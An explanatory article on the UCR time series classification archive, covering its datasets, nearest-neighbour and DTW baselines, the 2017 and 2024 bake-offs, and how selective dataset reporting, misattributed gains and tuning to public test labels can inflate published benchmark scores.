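# Why benchmark datasets can create an illusion of progress: lessons from the UCR time series archive

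## What the UCR archive is and how methods are compared on it

The UCR Time Series Archive is a free collection of labelled datasets that researchers use to test time series classification methods. A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, usually taken over time, such as a heartbeat trace or the power draw of a freezer. A classification method learns from labelled examples, then assigns each new series as a whole to one of a fixed set of classes. Eamonn Keogh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Riverside, and T. Folias started the archive in 2002 with sixteen datasets. Its curators, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, reported in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) that at least a thousand published papers had used it.

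A shared collection like the UCR archive is a benchmark, which means that everyone runs their method on the same data and readers can compare the scores. Published scores on the archive have kept rising, but researchers, including the archive's curators, disagree about how much more useful the methods have become. The worry is an illusion of progress, in which benchmark scores rise but usefulness on real problems doesn't, or nobody checks whether it does.

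### GunPoint, a typical dataset

The best-known dataset in the archive is GunPoint, which Chotirat Ratanamahatana and Keogh made in 2003 by filming two actors, a woman and a man. In some recordings, the actor draws a replica gun from a hip holster, aims it at a target at eye level and puts it back. In the others, the actor makes the same movement with an empty hand, pointing a finger instead of the gun. The researchers kept only the horizontal position of the centre of the hand in each frame, so each five-second action became a series of 150 numbers. The task is to tell from that series alone whether the actor held a gun.

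The two kinds of curve look much alike. Keogh labels their phases in his tutorial slides, *Data Mining and Machine Learning in Time Series Databases*. In both, the hand rests, rises to shoulder level and holds steady. The gun curve has an extra wrinkle near the start, where the hand moves above the holster and then down to grasp the weapon. A good classifier has to detect that wrinkle and ignore differences between the actors.

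Every dataset in the archive comes as two text files, one for training and one for testing. Each row holds one series, with the class label first and the measurements after it. GunPoint has 50 training series and 150 test series, and everyone who downloads it gets this same default split. The split is fixed so that results can match exactly. If two people run the same deterministic method on it and get different answers, one of them has a bug or has misread the method.

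The curators also z-normalise most of the series. They subtract the mean of a series from each of its values and divide by its standard deviation. The result has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps only the shape of the original. Dau and colleagues concede that the raw height of the hand would help a little on GunPoint. But a classifier that relied on height would do badly if someone filmed more test data a week later with the camera zoomed in or the female actor in high heels. Normalisation therefore removes in advance one cue that could raise the score on a test set and still be worthless outside it.

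Mistakes in this step can distort the results of many papers. Bagnall, Lines and colleagues (2016), in *The great time series classification bake off*, found that most authors quoted an error of 17.9% for a standard baseline on the Coffee dataset, and that most new methods easily beat it. But the data file was not normalised, and the same baseline makes no errors once it is.

The archive grew from 16 datasets to 45, then to 85 in the summer of 2015 and 128 in the autumn of 2018. Researchers at the University of East Anglia donated over half of the 85. In that version, the series ranged from 24 to 2,709 points, the training sets from 16 to 8,926 series, and the number of classes from 2 to 60. Twenty datasets had 50 training series or fewer. The largest group, 29 of the 85, came from images rather than measurements over time. Their makers had traced the outline of a leaf, a bone or a fish and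 unrolled it into a line. For the 2018 release, the curators filmed the two GunPoint actors again, fifteen years later, and built three more datasets from the old and new footage. In the briefing document for that release, *The UCR Time Series Classification Archive*, Dau, Keogh and colleagues (2018) say that the 43 additions stay as their donors supplied them, normalised or not.

### Why Keogh built it

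Before the UCR archive, researchers usually tested a new method on one dataset, often an artificial one they had made themselves, sometimes to show off the method. Papers rarely shared data, so their results were hard to compare.

Keogh and Kasetty (2002), in *On the need for time series data mining benchmarks*, surveyed how papers tested their new methods, eventually covering more than 350 papers. According to *A Benchmark Study on Time Series Clustering* (2020), these papers compared their new method with a median of one rival method and a mean of 0.91, and the average method was tested on 1.85 datasets. Keogh and Kasetty then reimplemented the contributions of more than two dozen papers and ran them on 50 real and very different datasets. They concluded that variation between datasets would have completely dwarfed much of the claimed improvement.

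If a method beats its rival by two percentage points on one dataset, but the gap between them varies by ten points in either direction as the data change, the two-point lead is almost no help in choosing a method for the next problem. Keogh and Kasetty found that small implementation details, which authors had not stated, could also shift results by more than the difference between methods. Bagnall and colleagues recount one such case, a paper in which Ge and Smyth compared their method with a plain distance measure but forgot to z-normalise the data for it. The plain measure did no better than guessing. In Keogh's account, the elaborate method classified 98% of the series correctly, and the plain measure classified 100% correctly once the data were z-normalised.

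The same slides include a table comparing eleven published similarity measures with that plain measure on two public datasets. The plain measure has error rates of 0.3% and 1.3%, while the lowest error rates among the eleven are 13.0% on one dataset and 11.6% on the other. Two datasets are few by Keogh's own standard, and he was arguing for one side, but the gaps are far too large to be explained by rounding.

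### Nearest neighbours and time warping

The plain measure is Euclidean distance, and the classifier built on it is about as simple as a classifier can be. To label a test series, one-nearest-neighbour classification (1-NN) finds the most similar training series and copies its label. Everything depends on what "similar" means. Euclidean distance compares the two series point by point, first with first and second with second. It squares each difference, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

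d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₘ − bₘ)²]

Euclidean distance handles shifts in timing poorly. For example, the series a = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) are both flat except for a single spike, which comes one step earlier in b. They differ by 1 at the second and third points, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. The distance between a and a series with no spike is only 1. Euclidean distance therefore places a closer to a flat line than to a series with the same spike one step earlier.

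Dynamic time warping (DTW) fixes this by letting a point in one series match a slightly earlier or later point in the other. In a grid with the points of a along one side and the points of b along the other, cell (i, j) holds the squared difference between aᵢ and bⱼ. A warping path runs from the first corner to the last, moving forward one place in a, in b or in both at each step. The DTW distance is the smallest sum of cell values along any such path. A computer finds it by working through the grid cell by cell, adding to each cell's value the smallest total among the three neighbours from which a path could have arrived.

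For the two spiked series, the path (1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3), (5,4), (5,5) matches the first two points of a to the first point of b, the spike in a to the spike in b, and the remaining zeros to each other. Every cell on the path holds 0, so the DTW distance is 0.

With no limit on warping, a path could match a brief blip to half of another series. Researchers therefore set a warping window, the maximum number of steps allowed between two matched points. The path above never matches points more than one step apart, so a window of one is enough. If the spike in a moves one place further, to (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), a window of one is too small to match the two spikes, and the distance is 1.41 again (after taking the square root). A window of two brings it back to 0. With a window of zero, DTW is the same as Euclidean distance.

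Researchers usually choose the window by classifying each training series using the others, at every width, and keeping the width with the fewest errors, or the narrowest if several tie. The results in the archive's tables vary by dataset. On CBF, a set of simulated curves, the chosen window cuts the error from 14.8% to 0.4%. On GunPoint, no width makes fewer training errors than zero, so both distances misclassify the same 13 of the 150 test series. On BeetleFly, which has only 20 training series, warping lowers the training error but raises the test error from 25% to 30%.

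1-NN with DTW became the baseline that new methods had to beat, and for years that was hard. Bagnall and colleagues cite comparisons from around 2008 in which none of eight other distance measures significantly improved on it across 38 datasets.

### Comparing methods over many datasets

The basic score on a single dataset is accuracy, the share of test series that a method labels correctly. Accuracy can shift a lot on a small test set. In BeetleFly, which has 20 test series, one changed label moves it by five points. A researcher once wrote to Bagnall's group because the group's DTW accuracies differed from the researcher's own by as much as 6% on some datasets, although DTW involves no randomness. The group had rounded the data to six decimal places and the researcher to eight.

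The remedy is resampling, which means pooling the training and test series, redrawing the two sets many times and averaging the accuracy. With resampling, the number of decimal places made no significant difference on any dataset. Resampling is now standard in what the field calls bake-offs, studies that rerun many published methods on the same datasets under one protocol. Bagnall and colleagues resampled each of 85 datasets 100 times. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023), a larger successor, used 30 resamples of each of 112 datasets.

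Researchers still have to reach an overall judgement from about a hundred accuracies for each method. The table below shows the accuracies that Bagnall and colleagues published for three methods on four datasets. The shapelet transform (ST) looks for short patterns that are characteristic of a class, BOSS counts how often certain patterns recur, and the elastic ensemble (EE) combines nearest-neighbour classifiers that use DTW and related distances. The figures in brackets are ranks, with 1 for the best method on that dataset.

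| Dataset | ST | BOSS | EE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | 0.999 (1) | 0.994 (2) | 0.974 (3) |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 0.953 (1) | 0.866 (3) | 0.951 (2) |
| FaceFour | 0.794 (3) | 0.996 (1) | 0.879 (2) |
| FiftyWords | 0.713 (2) | 0.702 (3) | 0.821 (1) |
| Average accuracy | 0.865 | 0.890 | 0.906 |
| Average rank | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

On these four datasets, ST has the best average rank but the worst average accuracy. Most comparisons in this field use ranks, because a point of accuracy does not mean the same thing on an easy dataset as on a hard one, and one lopsided result can distort an average. But ranks ignore the size of a lead, so ST's lead of 0.002 over EE on ItalyPowerDemand counts as much as BOSS's lead of 0.117 over EE on FaceFour. The four datasets were chosen to make rank and accuracy disagree; over all 85, ST ranks ahead of BOSS and BOSS ahead of EE.

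The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the usual way to check whether a difference in rank between two methods could be luck. It takes the difference in accuracy on each dataset, orders the differences by size while ignoring their sign, and adds up the positions of the wins and of the losses. ST beats EE by 0.002 and 0.025, the smallest and second smallest gaps, and loses by 0.085 and 0.108, the third and fourth. The wins add up to 3 and the losses to 7. If the two methods were really equal, each gap could as easily have gone the other way, which makes sixteen equally likely patterns. Ten of them give a split at least this uneven, so the p-value is 10/16, or 0.625, and the test finds no significant difference. Even if one method had won on all four datasets, the p-value would be 2/16, or 0.125, still above the customary threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test of this kind needs at least six datasets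 to get below that threshold, more than three times Keogh and Kasetty's average of 1.85.

To compare more than two methods, researchers first run a Friedman test to check whether the methods' ranks differ by more than chance. They then apply the Wilcoxon test to every pair, using Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many pairs because some are likely to look different by chance. The results go into a critical difference diagram, which places each method on a horizontal line at its average rank and uses a thick bar to join methods that do not differ significantly. In an example that Dau and colleagues reproduce, a general-purpose method called Rotation Forest has the best average rank of five methods, 2.28, but a bar joins it to two of the others, so the tests do not show that it is better than those two.

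Middlehurst and colleagues warn that these diagrams can mislead. The diagrams hide the size of the differences between methods, and a method's position depends on which other methods are included. Without BOSS in the table above, ST and EE would win two datasets each and tie at an average rank of 1.5, so ST's lead over EE came entirely from including BOSS. The diagrams also can't show whether the archive represents other problems. A low p-value makes it unlikely that a method's lead across these datasets is due to chance. Expecting the same lead on other problems requires the further assumption that the datasets resemble those problems and that nobody has fitted the method to the datasets.

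### Three explanations of rising scores

*Bake off redux* includes, at the end, an exchange with an unnamed reviewer who made this point. The reviewer asked for a response to "O Rei vai nu", Portuguese for "the king is naked". Dozens to hundreds of papers propose new classifiers, and each seems to improve on earlier results, which the reviewer found "somewhat implausible". Yet the reviewer claimed that 99% of papers that classify time series to solve a real problem just use simple nearest neighbour. The reviewer cited six papers but gave no count, so the figure is best read as an impression. The reviewer offered three explanations and left a fourth line open with question marks.

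The apparent progress might be mostly overfitting to the archive. Researchers have seen the test results on these datasets for years and keep the design choices that happen to suit these datasets, so the scores overstate how well a method will do on new data. If that is right, the gains should shrink on newly collected datasets, even ones of the same kind.

Another possibility is that the methods do perform as well as their scores suggest, but on data so contrived that the archive is a bad proxy for the problems people want to solve. New datasets in the same tidy format would not expose this, because the gains would hold on them and fade only on raw data, such as a hospital or factory produces.

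The last possibility is that the sophisticated methods really are better, but other researchers do not know how to use them. In that case, researchers who stay with nearest neighbour are getting less accurate results than they could, and anyone who tried the newer methods on a real problem would see the benefit. All three explanations can also be true at once, to different degrees for different methods.

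The three authors replied separately. Bagnall accepted that overfitting was a risk but said he saw the same pattern of performance on the study's 30 new datasets. Middlehurst said the clean format used in research might not match the data in many applications, but he did not believe the progress was an illusion. Schäfer thought that people outside machine learning use whatever the common software libraries contain. Bagnall had also remarked that experts in other fields tend to stick to the methods they know, and the reviewer replied that perhaps they stick to what works. The reviewer did not think the authors had really answered the question.

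## The view that time series classification has advanced

The case for real progress rests mainly on the two bake-offs, because their organisers reran other people's methods instead of relying on published scores. The earlier one, printed in 2017, also showed that many claimed gains were not real.

### The 2017 bake-off

Bagnall and colleagues reimplemented 18 recent methods, all from high-impact conferences or journals, and ran each on 100 resamples of 85 datasets. They compared the methods with two baselines, 1-NN with DTW (with the warping window tuned on the training data) and Rotation Forest, an ensemble of decision trees that makes no explicit use of the order of the measurements. The average accuracies of the two baselines differed by at most 0.02 percentage points.

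Only nine of the 18 methods were significantly more accurate than both baselines, DTW and Rotation Forest, which anyone can run with standard software. Four more beat DTW but not Rotation Forest, two did not differ significantly from either, and three were significantly worse than both, including Fast Shapelets, which trailed DTW by 7.4 points on average. The authors called their findings "surprising, and a little embarrassing". Some of the shortfall may come from the reimplementations, since the team reproduced published results with varying success.

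The gains that survived were large. The best method, COTE, was 8.1 points more accurate than DTW on average, and significantly more accurate on 82 of the 85 datasets. COTE combines 35 classifiers, each using the raw series, shapelets, the series' frequencies, or its autocorrelation (how closely it resembles a delayed copy of itself). Members of Bagnall's group had invented COTE and worried that its win would make readers doubt the study, so they released all their code and results.

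They also explained the win by arguing that different datasets call for different kinds of feature. On the 13 datasets where pattern-counting methods such as BOSS did best, the best general-purpose classifiers were 15 points less accurate on average. On the 18 where general-purpose classifiers did best, the pattern-counting methods were 5 points behind. A method that combines several kinds of feature is less likely to suit a dataset badly, though COTE still came 22nd of 37 on FaceFour.

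### The 2024 bake-off and the size of the gain

*Bake off redux* (Middlehurst et al., 2024) compared 40 classifiers, including DTW, on the archive's 112 datasets with series of equal length. The table shows the average accuracies of some of the classifiers over 30 resamples.

| Method | Year | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN DTW | baseline | 0.756 |
| Elastic ensemble (EE) | 2015 | 0.811 |
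| BOSS | 2015 | 0.834 |
| Proximity Forest | 2019 | 0.837 |
| ROCKET | 2020 | 0.868 |
| HIVE-COTE 1 | 2020 | 0.879 |
| HIVE-COTE 2 | 2021 | 0.891 |
| MultiROCKET+Hydra | 2022 | 0.884 |
| QUANT | 2023 | 0.867 |

HIVE-COTE 2, a descendant of COTE, mislabels 10.9% of test series on average, compared with 24.4% for 1-NN DTW. That is a difference of 13.5 points, or more than half of DTW's errors. In the authors' comparison of DTW with the best method from each of eight types, HIVE-COTE 2 ranks first and DTW last on all five performance measures.

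Part of this gap may come from the DTW baseline. EE's lead over DTW grew from 3.5 points in 2017 to 5.5 in 2024, and BOSS's lead grew from 5.7 to 7.8, although the methods were essentially the same. Either the added datasets suit DTW less well or the 2024 version of DTW was weaker. The 2017 team tuned the warping window, and the 2024 paper does not give the window it used. Subtracting two or three points for this still leaves a gain of more than ten.

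Most of that gain had come by 2020. HIVE-COTE 2 is only 1.2 points better than its predecessor, and neither of the two later methods in the table beats it. Bagnall told a reviewer that the scope for improving general accuracy was narrowing.

### How the two leading methods work

MultiROCKET+Hydra slides thousands of filters along each series and passes a summary of their outputs to a simple classifier. A filter is a short list of numbers. At each position, the computer multiplies each number by the measurement it lines up with and adds the products.

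For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) fits on the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) in three positions, and its outputs are −1, 2 and −1, so one in three is positive. If the spike comes one step earlier, the outputs are 2, −1 and 0, and again one in three is positive. On a flat series of zeros, no output is positive. The share of positive outputs therefore separates the spike from a flat line in both positions, which Euclidean distance could not do.

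MultiROCKET uses filters of nine numbers, each either −1 or 2. It applies them with gaps of various sizes between the points each filter covers, a technique called dilation, so that they can respond to slow changes as well as brief ones. It runs them over both the original series and its first differences, the changes from each point to the next. For each filter, it records the share of outputs that are positive, along with the mean value, average position and longest unbroken run of those positive outputs. This gives about 50,000 features for each series.

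Hydra adds counts of recurring patterns. It arranges random filters in 64 groups of eight and, at every position in the series, adds one to the count of the filter with the largest output in each group. A ridge classifier then scores each class using a weighted sum of the features from both parts. It fits the weights to the training labels but penalises large weights, which limits overfitting when there are many features and few training examples. This last step is quick, and it is the only one that uses the labels.

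HIVE-COTE 2 instead trains four classifiers on different kinds of feature and combines their votes:

- The shapelet transform classifier (STC) samples thousands of short stretches from the training series and records how closely each series matches each stretch.
- The temporal dictionary ensemble (TDE) turns short windows of a series into "words" made of a few letters and counts the words.
- DrCIF takes random intervals of the series, of its differences and of its frequency spectrum, and builds decision trees on statistics such as the mean and slope of each interval.
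- The Arsenal is an ensemble of ROCKET classifiers, the forerunners of MultiROCKET.

Each of the four classifiers gives a probability for every class. HIVE-COTE 2 estimates each one's accuracy from the training data and weights it by that estimate raised to the fourth power.

Middlehurst and co-authors illustrate the vote with a three-class example. STC, with an estimated accuracy of 82% and a weight of 0.45, gives class 2 a probability of 0.8. The Arsenal (accuracy 70%, weight 0.24) gives it 0.6. TDE (59%, 0.12) and DrCIF (58%, 0.11) rate class 1 most likely, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The weighted totals are 0.53 for class 2 and 0.29 for class 1, so the ensemble predicts class 2. A plain average of the probabilities would have predicted class 1.

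### What the ranks hide

Both bake-offs rely heavily on ranks, which ignore how much more accurate one classifier is than another. In 2017, EE was significantly more accurate than DTW on 81 of the 85 datasets, while the shapelet transform was on only 68. But the shapelet transform's average gain was 6.1 points, compared with 3.5 for EE. Counting wins would therefore put EE ahead, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about the total number of errors.

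A significant difference can also be tiny. In 2024, MultiROCKET+Hydra ranked significantly above plain MultiROCKET, although their average accuracies were 0.884 and 0.881.

The order of methods on a critical difference diagram can even contradict a direct comparison. WEASEL 2.0, a relative of BOSS, beat QUANT on 57 datasets and lost to it on 51, but it has the worse average rank when the diagram includes all eight leading methods. The bars can also mislead. Because the test treats each pair separately, it can find that A is significantly better than B, and B significantly better than C, but find no significant difference between A and C. The diagram then shows no bar between A and C.

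For these reasons, Middlehurst and colleagues also printed a matrix showing the average difference, wins and losses, and p-value for every pair of classifiers. The matrix weakens their conclusion that HIVE-COTE 2 is significantly better than MultiROCKET+Hydra on the archive. HIVE-COTE 2 wins on 59 datasets and loses on 46, with an average lead of 0.7 points and a p-value of 0.10.

### The reply to the reviewer

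The reviewer who suspected an illusion quoted an earlier paper in which Bagnall had found 1-NN with a tuned DTW hard to beat. Bagnall replied that this was true at the time, but that 1-NN DTW was no longer competitive, since only two of the 40 classifiers had failed to be significantly better than it. (Three have a lower average accuracy than DTW, so either the count is off by one or one of the three wins on rank alone.)

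Bagnall accepted that archive overfitting was a risk but argued that such a large and varied collection was hard to overfit unless information from the test sets leaked into training. "You cannot memorise test instances if you do not see them," Bagnall wrote.

The point about memorising is limited, because a researcher can fit a design to the archive just by keeping the changes that raise its published scores. The authors say that HIVE-COTE's developers judged every advance on these datasets for more than five years. DrCIF, one of HIVE-COTE's four parts, uses catch22, a set of 22 statistics chosen partly for how well they performed on the UCR datasets. Such tuning could plausibly explain a lead of a point or so between two top methods, but it is a much less convincing explanation for a lead of about ten points over DTW, especially when methods as different as MultiROCKET+Hydra and HIVE-COTE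 2 both have one.

The reviewer also objected that researchers refine complicated methods but leave 1-NN as it is, when they could, for example, smooth the data first or use several neighbours instead of one. Proximity Forest gives some idea of how much refinement can help. This forest of decision trees, built on DTW and related distances, is 8 points more accurate than 1-NN DTW but 5 points less accurate than HIVE-COTE 2. So better use of distances closes more than half of the gap between 1-NN DTW and HIVE-COTE 2, and the newer kinds of feature seem to account for the rest.

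Bagnall also cited applications where specialised classifiers had helped, such as detecting forged spirits, electrical devices in scanned luggage and nuisance call centres. These are real problems from outside the archive, but most of the examples come from Bagnall's own group. They show that experts in the methods can benefit from them, but not that other people would.

### The picture in 2026

Deep neural networks have not come to dominate this field as they have image recognition. The best one in the 2024 bake-off, H-InceptionTime, has an average accuracy of 0.876 but does very badly on some datasets. Among the eight leading methods, it ranks sixth on datasets with fewer than 100 training series and third on those with 700 or more, so a shortage of training data may be holding it back. Pretrained classifiers such as Mantis and TimEE offer a way around that shortage because they are first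 trained on other series. The 2024 bake-off included neither, so it cannot show whether they beat HIVE-COTE 2. A fair test would also have to exclude the archive's test series from the pretraining data.

Recent work on simpler methods suggests that many choices researchers argue over matter little. Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, compared six software libraries that turn a series into a list of summary statistics, along with three simple baselines. The smallest library, catch22, computes 22 features, and the largest, tsfresh, computes 783. They tested each feature set with the same kind of linear classifier on 30 resamples of 124 datasets. Tsfresh did best, but 85.3% of pairwise comparisons were ties. They avoided average ranks because, in their view, ranking imposes "a false sense of hierarchy on statistically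 similar results".

They did not test HIVE-COTE 2 or MultiROCKET+Hydra, so the ties they found are not evidence against these leading methods. How a researcher uses the features can matter more than which library they come from. In the 2024 bake-off, tsfresh features had an average accuracy of 0.799 with feature selection and a random forest, and 0.855 with Rotation Forest and no feature selection.

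HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra therefore still have the best-documented claim to the lead, and Middlehurst and colleagues suggest starting with either on a new problem. In practice, the choice may depend on speed. Training on all 142 datasets in the study (the 112 plus the 30 additional ones) took HIVE-COTE 2 eleven days of computing time and MultiROCKET+Hydra 80 minutes. QUANT, which only records how the values are distributed within fixed intervals, took 13 minutes and was 2.4 points less accurate than HIVE-COTE 2 on the archive. The authors think there is a case for using QUANT by default, at least for a first look at the data.

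## The view that gains come from selective reporting and repeated tuning

In the 2017 bake-off, half of the 18 published methods failed to beat both baselines. Dau and colleagues introduced the 128-dataset version of the archive a year later, and in the same paper they described how a weak method can appear strong in published results. Its inventors can report only the datasets on which it performs well, credit its gains to the wrong cause, or tune it against test sets whose labels are public. Bagnall was a co-author, so the criticism does not come only from people who doubt the field's progress.

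### Choosing the datasets

Cherry-picking means reporting a method only on the datasets where it does well. To show the effect, Dau and colleagues wrote an extract from an invented paper about a new distance measure called FQT. It compares FQT with Euclidean distance on 20 datasets from the archive, using 1-NN and the default split for both. FQT has the lower error on all 20, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Here are seven of the 20 rows.

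| Dataset | Euclidean error | FQT error | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 14.8% | 8.0% | 6.8 |
| Herring | 48.4% | 42.2% | 6.2 |
| BirdChicken | 45.0% | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| Trace | 24.0% | 21.0% | 3.0 |
| Wine | 38.9% | 37.0% | 1.9 |
| ECG200 | 12.0% | 11.0% | 1.0 |
| Strawberry | 6.2% | 5.4% | 0.8 |

The paper is invented, but its numbers are real. FQT, short for "First Quarter Truncation", throws away the first 25% of every series and computes the Euclidean distance on the rest. As one would expect, this doesn't help in general. If a win means cutting the error by at least one percentage point, FQT wins on 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive and draws or loses on the other 66. The 20 datasets in the extract are those 19 plus Strawberry, where the gain is just under a point. The losses also tend to be larger than the wins. On MedicalImages, for example, FQT raises the error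 from 32% to about 55%.

A significance test would not have caught this selective reporting, because the test is valid only if nobody looked at the results before choosing the datasets. With twenty wins out of twenty, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of about 0.000002. The numbers in the table are all correct, although some of the gains are tiny in absolute terms. On ECG200, Wine and BirdChicken, the whole improvement comes from one test series.

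Dau and colleagues accept that any reader would laugh at FQT once the paper explained it. But they point out that many other possible algorithms would also do slightly better on a few datasets and much worse on most, and that an author could make many of these sound sensible. The invented paper suggests one way to do this when it states, truthfully, that FQT is a metric. Being a metric makes searching a large database faster but has no bearing on whether the labels are right. The curators call this "mathiness", a term they borrow from Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt for mathematics that impresses readers without making anything clearer.

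How often real researchers cherry-pick is much harder to establish. Dau and colleagues quote three papers that used 11, 22 and 48 datasets without justifying the choice, and stress that they are not accusing anyone of dishonesty. They complain that an outsider can't tell a fair selection from a biased one. From about 2006 to 2011, people who wanted the archive had to promise informally to test on all of it. The curators suspect that some who broke the promise avoided citing the archive so as not to draw attention to the breach.

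The 2017 bake-off gives some indirect evidence. According to Bagnall and colleagues, the inventors of the three methods that did significantly worse than DTW across the 85 datasets had tested them on far fewer: 33 for Fast Shapelets, 20 for BOP and 19 for SAXVSM. The inventors of a fourth method, a variant of DTW that also compares the changes from point to point, had tested it on 20 datasets and claimed that it beat DTW. On all 85 it was only 0.4 points ahead, which was not significant. This suggests that a good result on about 20 datasets is a poor guide to results on the other 65, however the researchers chose the 20. It doesn't prove that anyone cherry-picked, since the archive used to be smaller and the main aim of Fast Shapelets was speed.

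Testing on part of the archive can still be reasonable, as Dau and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has designed a method only for heartbeat traces can fairly test it on those alone. The curators also praise Jon Hills and colleagues, who tested the shapelet transform on 17 datasets and explained that they had picked ones with relatively few series because the algorithm was slow. Readers can check that reason against the archive's list of dataset sizes. An updated version of the shapelet transform later came second in the bake-off on all 85 datasets, so in this case the partial test had not made a bad method look good. The curators reject the more common excuse of limited space, because a single diagram can summarise any number of datasets.

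### Crediting the wrong cause

A method can also gain accuracy for a reason its inventors did not intend. Dau and colleagues suspect this explains the gains in a good share of the several hundred papers that report beating the archive's baselines. Their example is wavelets. A wavelet transform rewrites a series as an overall average plus a list of differences, from broad (the first half against the second half) to fine (one point against the next). Several papers had reported that wavelets improve classification and credited this "multi-resolution" view, which captures coarse and fine patterns together.

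The curators tested the idea on the noisy simulated curves in CBF, using the Haar wavelet, which is the simplest kind. The table shows the error of 1-NN with Euclidean distance after different treatments of the data.

| Treatment of each series | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.148 |
| Haar wavelets, first 32 numbers kept | 0.050 |
| Averages of 32 equal segments | 0.050 |
| Smoothing with a moving average | 0.055 |
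| Smoothing, then wavelets or segment averages | 0.057 |

Wavelets and plain averaging both remove about two thirds of the errors, and their results match for a mathematical reason. For example, averaging the series (3, 5, 4, 8) in pairs gives 4 and 6. The Haar transform records the overall average, 5, then half the difference between the averages of the two halves, (4 − 6)/2 = −1, and then the differences inside each pair. If we keep only the first two numbers, their sum is 4 and their difference is 6, which are the pair averages. The shortened wavelet version therefore holds the same information as the averages. This is true whenever the original and shortened lengths are both powers of two, as they are for CBF (128 and 32). The nearest training series is then always the same under both methods, so 1-NN makes the same predictions.

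Segment averages represent the series at only one scale, yet they do exactly as well as wavelets, so the multi-resolution view cannot explain the lower error. The more likely cause is that averaging removes noise. A moving average, which replaces each point with the mean of its neighbouring points, achieves nearly the same error, and adding wavelets to the smoothed data does not reduce it further.

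This argument is close to a proof for CBF, but it is weaker as an account of the wider literature because it covers only one dataset and one kind of wavelet. Euclidean distance is also easy to improve on for CBF. FQT made its largest gain there, and DTW with a tuned window does far better than anything in the table. Li and colleagues do provide some independent support. They had earlier recommended wavelets for classification, but when they later examined whether smoothing explained their results, they found that wavelets were not significantly better than simple smoothing.

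Crediting a gain to the wrong part of a method can mislead other researchers, even if it makes no difference to a hospital that only wants fewer errors. Those researchers may work for months on extending an idea that did nothing, when five minutes with a smoothing function would have given them the same accuracy. They may also apply the method to data that has no noise to remove. The usual check is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a method to see whether the gain disappears. *A tale of two toolkits, report the third* (2020) reports an ablation by HIVE-COTE's developers. Removing the slow elastic ensemble lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points, with accuracy falling on 48 of 85 datasets and rising on 33.

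Simple changes such as smoothing could plausibly account for many of the smaller gains. Of the 13 methods that significantly beat DTW in 2017, nine did so by less than three points on average. Bagnall and colleagues remark that methods with a small lead may only be making up for DTW's weaknesses on problems where it was never suitable. Smoothing is much less likely to explain COTE's lead of 8.1 points. Schäfer, who invented BOSS, openly presented noise reduction as part of its design.

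### Tuning to the test results

Anyone who downloads the archive gets the test labels along with the data. Most papers use the default split unchanged so that readers can compare the results with earlier ones. Gay and Lemaire (2019) started from this habit when they criticized how the field tests its methods in *Should we Reload Time Series Classification Performance Evaluation?*. Because the split is fixed, thousands of people have been making design choices while looking at the same test labels.

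Dau and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit fitting to the test set. Explicit fitting uses the test labels directly, for instance by stopping a model's training when its test accuracy peaks. Implicit fitting would occur if a researcher saw a graph of test error on CBF at different amounts of smoothing, then published a new version of DTW with smoothing set to 10 "by default". The researcher would have used the test labels to pick the default, even though the program doesn't use them when it runs.

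Some well-known methods have been fitted to the test data. When Bagnall and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for SAXVSM, they looked at its code, wrote to its author and concluded that the parameters had been chosen using the test data. The published error on the Beef dataset was 3.3%, or one mistake in 30 test series, far lower than any other method's. BOSS had a similar problem, apparently by accident. A mix-up between versions of the code meant that one setting minimised the error on the test data instead of the training data, and the published accuracies were about one point too high on average. This inflation was small compared with BOSS's lead over DTW, which was still 5.7 points after the correction.

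Small test sets make such fitting easier, because one lucky prediction can raise accuracy by several percentage points. In BeetleFly, which has 20 test series, it adds five. A researcher who tries many small changes will see many such jumps and may mistake some of them for progress. Luck can also make a dataset look solved. Dau and colleagues list 12 datasets on which at least one method has scored 100%, including BirdChicken, which also has 20 test series. A method with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 20 right about one time in eight.

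### How much luck can add

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a researcher tries ten variants of a method on a dataset with 20 test series. All ten have a true accuracy of 0.80, so each gets 16 right on average, and their mistakes are independent. The standard error of each measured accuracy, its typical distance from the true value, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09.

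The best of the ten will get 18.5 right on average, an accuracy of about 0.93. There is a 90% chance that at least one variant gets 18 or more right. If the researcher publishes only the winner, readers will see an improvement of about 13 points where there is none.

Averaging over the whole archive shrinks the effect. Suppose accuracy on each of the 128 datasets has a standard error of 0.05, as it would with 64 test series and a true accuracy of 0.80. If chance errors on different datasets are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.05/√128, or about 0.0044. The best of ten equally good variants will then look better than it is by 1.54 × 0.0044, or about 0.7 percentage points. This overstatement grows slowly as more variants are tried, to 1.1 points for the best of 100 and 1.4 for the best of 1,000.

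These figures assume that the researcher picks one variant for the whole archive. Someone who picks the best of ten separately for each dataset adds 1.54 × 0.05, or 7.7 points, to every score, and averaging across datasets doesn't remove this inflation. It is nearly as large as COTE's lead over DTW in 2017, so choosing parameters by test error on each dataset can make a method look like a major advance. The bake-offs largely rule this out, because their organisers reran the methods and tuned the parameters on training data alone.

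Picking one variant for the whole archive is harder to rule out, since nobody can repeat the process by which a method was designed. The effect of this choice, 0.7 points, equals the gap between HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra in the 2024 bake-off. The next method, a shapelet method called RDST, is another 0.8 points behind. Luck in choosing between variants could therefore decide the order of the top few methods. But HIVE-COTE 2 leads 1-NN DTW by 13.5 points, about twenty times the effect of choosing a variant.

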